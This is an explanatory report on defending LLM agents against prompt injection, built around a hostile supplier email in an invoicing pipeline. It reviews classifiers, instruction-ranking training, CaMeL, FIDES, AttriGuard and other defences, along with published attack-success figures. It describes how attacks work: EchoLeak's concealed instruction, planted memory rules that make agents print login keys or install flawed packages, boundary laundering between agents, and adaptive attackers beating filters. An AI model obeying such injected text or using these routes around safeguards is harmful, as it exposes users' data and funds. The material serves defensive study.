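Victims may not know enough to report an attack. The EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer wouldn't have named the source, and the employee might have seen nothing unusual except a broken image. Microsoft could look for earlier attacks more easily because it runs the service, but neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral explain how the company established that no customers had lost data.

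## Filters and model training against injected instructions

Some defences try to make a model less likely to obey injected text. Developers can mark untrusted content, run classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs, and train the model to give some sources more authority than others. Each can lower the probability that an injected instruction causes harm, such as a wrong payment, but none can reduce it to zero. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, and ServiceNow's agents copied a confidential ticket while the company's prompt injection protection was on.

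### Marking untrusted content

In spotlighting, one of the defences that Wang tested, the host program marks outside text and uses the system prompt to instruct the model to treat it as data. Google's guidance for developers of browser agents (Chrome for Developers, 2026) compares two ways to mark the text. Delimiters, such as a pair of tags around the text, use few tokens but are weak if an attacker can imitate them. Base64 encoding, which rewrites the text in a limited set of characters, prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. Google considers delimiters suitable for low-risk uses and encoding for high-risk ones.

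Encoding only protects the boundary. To summarise an encoded email, the model has to decode it, and any sentence an attacker put in it can then influence the summary.

The marks also help only the model that receives them. If the invoicing company marks the supplier's email for model A, model A still writes an unmarked summary, which model B reads as internal text. The company could mark the summary too, but model B's task is to turn it into a payment, so model B has to use the account number it contains.

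### Classifiers before and after the model

An input classifier checks content for injected instructions before the model acts on it. Google recommends scanning tool descriptions and page content before an agent uses any tool, and then scanning each tool's output. If the classifier finds an injection, the program returns an error instead of the content.

Discarding content can stop the user's task as well as the attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a classifier that discards content. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than a specially trained model, but the agent it protected completed only 16 percent of users' tasks.

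False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the company receives 10,000 emails, ten of them hostile, and its classifier catches 90 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag nine attacks and about 100 legitimate emails. If the company discards them all, it loses real invoices, and if an employee reviews them, about 11 of every 12 will be legitimate.

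An output classifier examines a model's proposed tool call. A critic is a model that compares the tool's name and arguments with the user's request, usually without reading the untrusted content. The injected text therefore can't influence the critic directly, but the critic also has less information. In the payment example, it would see a request to pay a supplier and a call containing an account number, but without the supplier database it couldn't tell whether the number was right.

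Anthropic combines both kinds of classifier in auto mode, a setting in some of its products. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and another classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer misses 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, 1 percent get through. But when an attack resembles ordinary business, the email that carries it and the tool call it causes may both look harmless. If the two layers tend to miss the same attacks, up to 10 percent get through.

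### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. In training, a model might read a web page that contradicts the user's request and receive a reward for following the user. Ideally, it learns to follow the order of authority that role tags are meant to convey.

This training needs many examples of attacks, which developers get through red-teaming, or attacking a system to test it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated red-teamer trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models. OpenAI used it to make its models more robust. OpenAI notes that its latest models already scored near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer show much improvement.

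Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily work better. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on attacks from a different automated tool. One tool had produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. When both copies were tested on three new attacks, the one trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks in the worst case and the other in 11, according to Help Net Security.

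The difference is only eight tasks, and the researchers had chosen tasks where simple attacks already worked on the original model. Still, the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of their four set-ups. They think this is partly because it contained many rewordings of the same few tricks.

The PIPETTE method collects more varied attacks and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf injections in AgentDojo succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. The extra caution didn't make the retrained Qwen3-4B less useful; it completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 percent before.

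Chrome for Developers warns that, even with built-in protection, it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself" because language models are probabilistic. Google therefore also recommends limits outside the model, such as restricting which sites an agent can interact with.

### Links that these defences miss

| Defence | Where it acts in the payment example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
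| Marking content | Around the email in model A's context | The influence of the email on model A's unmarked summary |
| Input classifier | On the email before model A reads it | Text that enters by another route, or a false account number without an instruction |
| Output classifier or critic | On model B's payment request | Where the account number came from |
| Training to rank instructions | Inside models A and B | An instruction that appears to come from a trusted source, or a false value that the model uses as data |

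The company could add a classifier between the two models, which would catch some instructions that model A repeated. But Wang's tests of defences showed that each new route needs its own check.

The email announcing new bank details can get past every defence in the table because, like the data injections that Choi and colleagues tested, it works without instructing a model. A classifier could flag every change of bank details, but a program with access to the supplier database could enforce that payment rule more reliably.

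### Test results from 2026

Developers publish many of their injection-resistance figures in system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives unusually detailed results. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, meaning that it reasons at length before answering:

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
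|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agent tasks | A fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition | Up to 15 | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Coding | An automated attacker trained on the same scenarios with earlier models | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | An automated attacker optimised directly on the test cases | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
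| Browser use | Professional red-teamers, in a test that Anthropic describes as adaptive | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The safeguards were probes in the coding and computer use tests, and auto mode in the browser tests. They made the biggest difference in the browser tests of other models. Auto mode reduced the attack success rate for Claude Mythos 5 from 29.7 percent of attempts to zero, and for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.08 percent. This is good evidence that filters can compensate for a model that often obeys injected text. Anthropic doesn't report each layer's contribution in these tests, so the results can't show whether the layers fail independently.

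The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reads too much into a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 percent in similar scenarios, and a new kind of attack could do better. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that attacks on auto mode in Claude Code had a 0.00 percent success rate in an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, but that a researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence could get past 12 published defences, usually with success rates above 90 percent.

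The newest figures come from OpenAI and Gray Swan, a security company that also supplied some of the tests in Anthropic's card. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in OpenAI's October results, GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust against direct attacks on the instruction ranking and 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection. The second figure is more relevant to the payment example but hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could adapt.

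In December 2026, Gray Swan published results from its own benchmark, in which each model faced up to 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a range from 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Nvidia publishes Nemotron's weights, so companies can run the model on their own computers, where they would have to add any filters themselves. A model offered through its developer's service may already have filters. For an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic warned that it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while other companies' public services might have included some.

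Because of such differences, figures from separate tests can't be ranked against each other. VentureBeat found a similar problem in older system cards, where Anthropic reported attack success over as many as 200 attempts and OpenAI reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. Results for the same model can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reported that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, while a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time.

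### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt may not be enough, because sending another email costs an attacker very little. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a better than even chance after 14. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1 percent success rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 40 percent of the time.

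Real attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the formula:

| Attempts | Predicted from the one-attempt rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates success here, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all companies are vulnerable to 10 percent of attempts and the other half to none. The average success rate is 5 percent, from which the formula predicts that an attacker who makes 50 attempts against each company will succeed at least once against 92 percent of them. The attacker would actually succeed against almost all the vulnerable companies, or about 50 percent of the total.

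The computer-use results for Claude Opus 5 show this concentration. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the average success rate of 0.54 percent had applied everywhere, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. The rate in the one vulnerable scenario was about 7.5 percent per attempt, so the average would greatly understate the risk to a company in a similar position.

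For the same reason, a safeguard can stop most attempts and still leave most scenarios open to a persistent attacker. In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 4.8 without extended thinking, probes reduced the success rate of attempts from 17.44 to 4.11 percent, a drop of about three-quarters. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell by less than a third, from 38 to 26 of 40.

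Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 5.7 million attempts in a public red-teaming challenge in November 2026, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, averaging about 133 successes each. The attempts counted were user messages, so the 2.8 percent isn't a success rate for indirect injection, but the results suggest that success depends on who the attacker is as well as on the number of attempts.

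The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts, so the success rate on a first attempt is a poor estimate of the rate on the fiftieth. One successful text may also work against many users of the same product. Resending the same email to a deterministic filter, however, does not improve the attacker's chances.

### Why imperfect filters are still useful

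Attackers can try again, which is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but a filter still helps. If it reduces the success rate from 5 to 0.5 percent, an attacker needs 139 independent attempts instead of 14 for an even chance of success. Sending that many emails to one company gives it more opportunities to notice the attack.

Suppose each email succeeds with probability 0.05, and each failure leads the company to detect and permanently block the attacker with probability 0.2. Even with unlimited emails, the chance that the attacker succeeds before the company blocks them is

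0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21.

Without detection, an attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. These numbers are invented, and a real attacker might return under another name, but the example shows why a company should record and investigate blocked attempts. Google recommends combining live alerts with later analysis of logs, trends and user feedback.

Anthropic says its tests let the attacker practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. That difference is less reassuring for a widely sold product, because attackers can buy a copy and practise on it without triggering warnings from the victim's filters.

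### A rule that the model refuses but leaves in place

An agent's refusal to follow an injected instruction protects only the session in which it happens. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested Claude Code and Codex on a simulated user's files, including text files where agents keep instructions and preferences between sessions. The researchers first planted a malicious rule in one of these text files. The agent then did a task that could trigger the rule, an unrelated task, and another task that could trigger it. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and rule.

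With Claude Opus 4.7, the results were:

| Planted rule | Followed in the first session | Followed in the third session | Still in the file at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that prints the user's private login key | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Install an old software package with known flaws | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

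Opus flagged the login-key rule as unsafe but never removed it. In an example the researchers describe, it also identified the credit-card rule as a likely injection, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it. A test that counted only harmful actions would record complete resistance to both rules, even though the next agent could still read them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the login-key rule in six of ten first sessions and all ten third sessions. The researchers think it became less likely to treat the rule as suspicious because its earlier work had already put the malicious code into the project. They warn that a user who switches from Opus to a weaker model, perhaps to stay within a usage limit, could expose the weaker model to a rule that Opus had refused. That risk is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because each sequence used only one model.

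Asking before deleting is reasonable, since an agent that freely edits its instructions could remove a rule the user wants. GPT-5.2 removed the login-key rule in all ten sequences and replaced it with a new safety rule. But it mistook the instruction to install the flawed package for a legitimate one and moved that instruction to the most trusted file in the workspace.

The study doesn't show how often an attacker could get such a rule into memory, because Gadgil and colleagues planted the rules directly. They had first tried to make the agents save rules from outside content, but this didn't easily work. A user could also introduce such a rule by copying a configuration file from a public website. The researchers recommend requiring explicit review of changes to important memory files and checking those files at the start of every session. A host program could also quarantine text that one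 model has flagged, so that the next model doesn't have to recognise it too.

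## Restricting what model output can reach

The invoicing company can also assume that an email will sometimes mislead model A or model B, and limit what a misled model can do. Ordinary code blocks every payment outside those limits. The code doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker can't get a payment past it by rewording the email or sending it repeatedly.

### Checks on the payment request

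A strict schema can cap the amount of a payment, and bound parameters protect a database query, but neither blocks the attacker's account number, because it is well formed. A list of allowed values does block it. Model B could supply a supplier's identifier instead of an account number, and the payment program could look up the account in the company's verified supplier list. A misled model could still choose the wrong supplier, but it couldn't direct the payment to an account outside the list.

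A false email could still lead Model B to pay Northgate Print for an order that Harbour Paper delivered. The payment program can catch many such errors by checking the company's own records to confirm that the order exists, belongs to this supplier, matches the amount and is still unpaid. An agent that issues refunds needs similar checks, such as whether the transaction exists and belongs to the logged-in customer. The server has to run these checks itself, because a model can generate text reporting that they passed even if they were never run.

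Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task requires. Model A needs no tools. The payment program's bank login could have a daily limit. Neither model should be able to edit the supplier list, because a misled model with that access could add the attacker's account before paying it. Writing these rules takes time in a large system. *AgentGuardian* (2026) proposes learning access rules instead. This could save work, but a company would still have to check that the learned rules don't permit too much.

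### Six patterns for limited agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* starts from a general rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Its six patterns therefore give up some flexibility:

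| Pattern | What the software enforces | What hostile text can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | The choice of action, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for that document |
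| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | The values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before the software handles any untrusted data | The data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | The step that used the prompt, such as a database query |

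In the paper's example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. If one model both reads the files and sends the email, a malicious file could make it send other documents elsewhere. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most get itself included in the email, which the attacker could also achieve by supplying a real invoice.

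### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-model pattern with a program written in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to pay the invoice in Harbour Paper's latest email:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short Python program to read the email, extract the amount and reference, look up Harbour Paper's account and make the payment.
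2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and reference. The interpreter stores these too.
4. The interpreter tracks the provenance of every value. If the program combines the email's reference with some fixed text, the result still counts as derived from the email.
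5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the arguments and their provenance against a security policy. For example, a rule could require the account to come from the supplier database. If a value breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks the call.

CaMeL separates planning from reading, so the agent can only follow paths in a plan based on trusted information. This property is called control-flow integrity. An email can't add a second payment or make the agent send out the supplier list, but it can still influence which of the planned paths the agent takes. If the program pays only when the quarantined model finds an invoice, the email helps determine whether a payment happens.

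CaMeL also needs the policy because an email can change the values that the program handles. If the planning model had written a program that takes the account number from the email, and no rule covered the payee, the interpreter would run the program and pay the attacker.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Tool-description poisoning therefore remains a threat, because the planning model reads the poisoned description before it writes the program. The guarantee also depends on the company writing suitable policies and the interpreter enforcing them correctly.

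### Why separately protected agents can still fail

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system of several agents can be unsafe even if each one runs CaMeL. They built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2 but without any data policies. In the database, they planted an instruction to email job applicants' data to an outside address. The user then asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service.

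The orchestrator and the database agent both followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as user requests. The notification agent's planning model therefore treated the planted instruction as trusted text and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Model A's summary could mislead model B in the same way, even if both ran CaMeL.

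They also prove, more generally, that no system with two or more agents and a tool that returns untrusted data has control-flow integrity as a whole if each agent can use a tool's result when it writes an instruction for another agent. Integrity fails because one agent's plan can depend on untrusted data that another agent passed on.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model can read the instruction but not the values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and preserves each value's provenance as the value passes between agents. In the payment example, the instruction could be to pay the attached invoice, with the invoice details in the named values.

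To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to systems with several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The benefit depended heavily on the model. Multi-CaMeL reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1 percent to zero, but no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL.

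The few attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents all used boundary laundering, so the tests support both the explanation and the fix. The tests don't cover the email with new bank details, because they included no data policies and an attacker can use a false account number without changing the plan.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL makes ordinary tasks harder because the planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. It needs to know in advance what format each tool returns, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions. They measured the remaining cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional work to four other agents:

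| Change in completed tasks | Average of five models | Average of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From no CaMeL to separate CaMeL agents | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
| From separate CaMeL agents to multi-CaMeL | −3.2 points | −0.85 points |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were the strongest models in the test, so even fewer tasks may be lost as models improve at planning. But a company that automates payments would still have to return about one task in seven to its employees if its work resembled this benchmark.

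He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, also tested CaMeL, on older models and tasks from AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38 percent of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 58 percent without it. Under attack, runs with CaMeL averaged 165 seconds instead of 11 and used about ten times as many input tokens.

A looser defence called IPIGuard also plans tool calls in advance, but lets the agent make additional calls to tools that only read data. With IPIGuard, Gemini completed 74 percent of ordinary tasks, more than with no defence. He and colleagues attribute part of this gain to better ordering of the tool calls. But attacks succeeded in 3.4 percent of cases on average, so the extra freedom probably made the agent somewhat less secure.

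### How FIDES tracks trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. Its planning model works step by step, as in an ordinary agent, instead of writing a complete program first. FIDES gives data two labels, one for whether the data is trusted and one for who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. Text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

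Before each tool call, FIDES checks these labels against a policy. One rule permits a consequential action only if both the agent's choice of action and its arguments are trusted. Another lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it. A policy can also set different requirements for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

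With these rules alone, an agent could soon do little, because a single untrusted email in its context makes everything it writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. If the plan depends on a fact about an email, such as whether it contains a meeting request, a quarantined model can answer yes or no. That answer carries only one bit, so a policy can safely allow it in many cases where it would block free text.

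The same idea is useful for the verified supplier list. FIDES labels a tool result based on everything that influenced it. If the supplier's name came from an email, the account number looked up under that name is untrusted too, even though it came from the company's own database. A strict policy would block the payment, but the company could make an exception for choices from a fixed list. A choice among 200 suppliers carries less than 8 bits, which is too little for an instruction or an arbitrary account number but enough to select the wrong supplier.

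FIDES formally guarantees confidentiality only for direct flows of data. An observer might still learn something about confidential data from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because the agent could hardly act on anything after reading confidential data.

### What the FIDES tests show

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the full protection, while the variables helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack:

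| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But average task completion across the four environments fell from 84 percent with an unprotected agent to 50 percent with FIDES. FIDES did better with o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Both o1 and the other model tested are now old, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

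The result of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to distrust more data or accept some risk. AgentDojo's own scoring also recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and decided that none was a real success. In some of the cases they reclassified across the tests, the benchmark had counted a blocked tool call as a successful attack. In others, the policy allowed the action.

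Many of the banking failures occurred because FIDES worked as intended. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a payment. A rule against following instructions in untrusted files has to block these requests, unless the company can verify in another way that the file is genuine.

### Permitted sequences of agents

ControlValve defends against control-flow hijacking attacks, which can exploit systems where an orchestrator chooses the next agent. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*. They first tested defences in which a model judges whether each agent's next action is relevant to the user's goal. These checks were unreliable, even with advanced models as judges. Jha and colleagues attribute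 this to vague definitions of relevance and to the judge seeing only part of what is happening.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) summarises the two stages of ControlValve. Before the task starts, a language model uses trusted information to draw up a graph of permitted transitions between agents and plain-language rules for each transition. During the task, a program first checks that the next step is in the graph. A model then judges whether the action and its context satisfy the rules for that transition.

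In the version of the company with an orchestrator, the graph could allow the payment agent to run only after the agent that checks bank details, so a false status report could no longer make the orchestrator skip the check. A rule for this transition could require the bank check to have approved the same account number that appears in the payment request. A program could enforce this rule more reliably than a model, because it only needs to compare two numbers.

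The graph alone doesn't control what each agent does. In tests by Triedman and colleagues, attacks often succeeded even when the order of agents was fixed, because one of the agents could run any program. The rules for each transition have to cover that risk, and they depend on one model to write them and another to apply them. If the first model writes rules that are too loose, they stay too loose for the whole task.

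### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard tests why an agent wants to make a particular tool call. If the user's request is the reason, the agent should still make the call when outside text has less power to direct it. He and colleagues test this by running part of the task again:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A second model rewrites the earlier tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and changes direct instructions into reports that the text contains them. A stricter setting also weakens claims that some action is necessary.
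3. The agent receives the same request and its own earlier actions again, but with the rewritten results, and proposes its next tool calls.
4. AttriGuard allows the original call if the agent proposes it again. If the agent calls the same tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.

The agent's earlier actions stay the same so that small differences don't build up into a different plan. If AttriGuard allows the call, the tool receives the original arguments, so imprecise rewriting doesn't corrupt them.

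He and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo with four standard kinds of attack. AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero in every setting. It increased Gemini's time per run from 11 seconds to about 32, but CaMeL took far longer. Most models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, but Llama 3.3 70B completed roughly 20 percent fewer travel tasks. Travel tasks can require up to 18 tool calls, and AttriGuard may wrongly block any of them.

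AttriGuard was also tested against an automated attacker that had full knowledge of the defence and could revise its text up to 200 times for each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases (7 percent) on Gemini and six (10 percent) on Llama. Against the other defences in this test, which did not include CaMeL, it succeeded in 25 to 82 percent of cases. Allowing 500 attempts per case did not change AttriGuard's result on Gemini. This is good evidence that AttriGuard is hard to defeat through repeated attempts, although with only 61 cases, the attacker's true success rate on Gemini could be as high as about 16 percent.

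All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The agent could reasonably regard the visit as part of the user's task, so it proposed the visit again when given the rewritten results. AttriGuard therefore protects least when the attacker's goal resembles something the user might want. The near-zero rates don't apply to attacks that need no tool call, or to cases where the user has authorised untrusted text to determine the harmful action. The researchers excluded these, which made up 62 of the 944 attack cases.

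### Recording refused actions in a provenance graph

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents ARM, a program that checks every tool call using a provenance graph. The graph links each call to the data it used and the data it returned, so ARM can follow a value through several steps. A call is only as trusted as the least trusted data behind it. If an agent summarises an untrusted email and another tool reformats the summary, the result is still untrusted. The graph can also give fields of one record different trust levels, such as marking a contact's name as trusted but not the email address.

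ARM also records the calls it refuses. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent request a protected file. The refusal may still reveal that the file exists, and the agent could include that fact in its next message. Ordinary provenance tracking finds no link between the file and the message, because the refused call returned no data from the file. ARM links the refused call to the next one and blocks that call too.

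Chinaei tested ARM in three hand-built scenarios, each requiring one of these features. ARM blocked all three attacks, while a simple baseline without a graph blocked none. The checks took less than a millisecond. The results show that the features work as designed, but the scenarios were too few and too closely matched to the features to show how well ARM would work in practice. The evaluation didn't measure how often ARM blocks legitimate calls.

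ARM can't determine whether a refusal influenced the agent, so its rule treats the next call as suspect. If ARM applied the published rule literally, one refusal could block every later call in the session, because each blocked call counts as another refusal. The rule would also miss an agent that waits a few steps before revealing what it learned. A company could reduce both problems by blocking only calls that send information outside and by watching for them over a longer period.

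### What happens to the supplier's email

An attacker might announce a new bank account or make a false claim about which supplier is due a payment, without giving either model an instruction. The defences would probably have these effects:

| Defence | The attacker's account | A wrong but valid supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Strict schema | Allows it | Allows it |
| Verified supplier list | Blocks it | Allows it |
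| Supplier list and order records | Blocks it | Blocks it unless that supplier has a matching unpaid order |
| CaMeL without a rule for the payee | Allows it | Allows it |
| CaMeL or FIDES with a rule that the choice of payee must be trusted | Blocks it | Blocks it, along with honest payments if the supplier's name comes from an email |
| ControlValve | Blocks it if a required bank check rejects the account | Allows it unless a rule covers this error |
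| AttriGuard | Allows it | Allows it |

AttriGuard would probably allow both payments because its rewriting keeps facts, including account numbers and names. Model B would propose the same payment again, since its user wants the invoice paid.

Checking payments against the supplier list and order records is the cheapest of these defences and among the most effective for this company. It works well because the payment program performs one narrow task and the company already has the facts needed for the check. An assistant that handles any employee request has no such list for most of its tool-call arguments. CaMeL and FIDES are more useful for that kind of assistant because they can apply general rules to tool calls that nobody anticipated.

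### When the argument has to come from outside

When a supplier changes banks, the company has to update its supplier list with an account number it can learn only from outside. A rule that rejects every untrusted account would leave that supplier unpaid. FIDES's banking tasks raised a similar problem, as did a task in which the user wanted a password reset link from an email. For the reset link, Costa and colleagues suggest letting the agent accept only links from trusted senders, whose addresses a mail server can authenticate. Applied to suppliers, the same check would stop a stranger who writes under the supplier's name, but not someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

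Chinaei discusses having a separate validator check a value and mark it as trusted. The validator has to be outside the language model's control, and its approval should apply only to that value. For a bank account, the validator could be an employee who calls the supplier on a number already in the company's records, rather than one from the email, which the attacker could have supplied. Costa and colleagues mention upgrading a document's label after a classifier checks it for injections, but warn that relying on such judgements can weaken the guarantee.

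Human confirmation is practical for such rare cases but less so for every tool call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Neither measures how often it happens. If the company pays 10,000 invoices a year and 50 suppliers change banks, an employee who confirms only the changes makes 50 decisions instead of 10,000 and has time to make a phone call for each. Similarly, He and colleagues suggest asking the user about calls that AttriGuard would otherwise block, which would reduce the harm from its false alarms.

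The employee also needs the right information. A request to approve a payment to Harbour Paper looks harmless if it leaves out the account number. The program should show the old and new accounts and where the new one came from. It should take these facts from its own records, because the attacker's email could influence an explanation written by model A or model B. After the employee approves, the program has to check that the account it is about to pay is exactly the one they saw. Google's confirmation feature for agents failed to make this kind of comparison before version 2.5.0.
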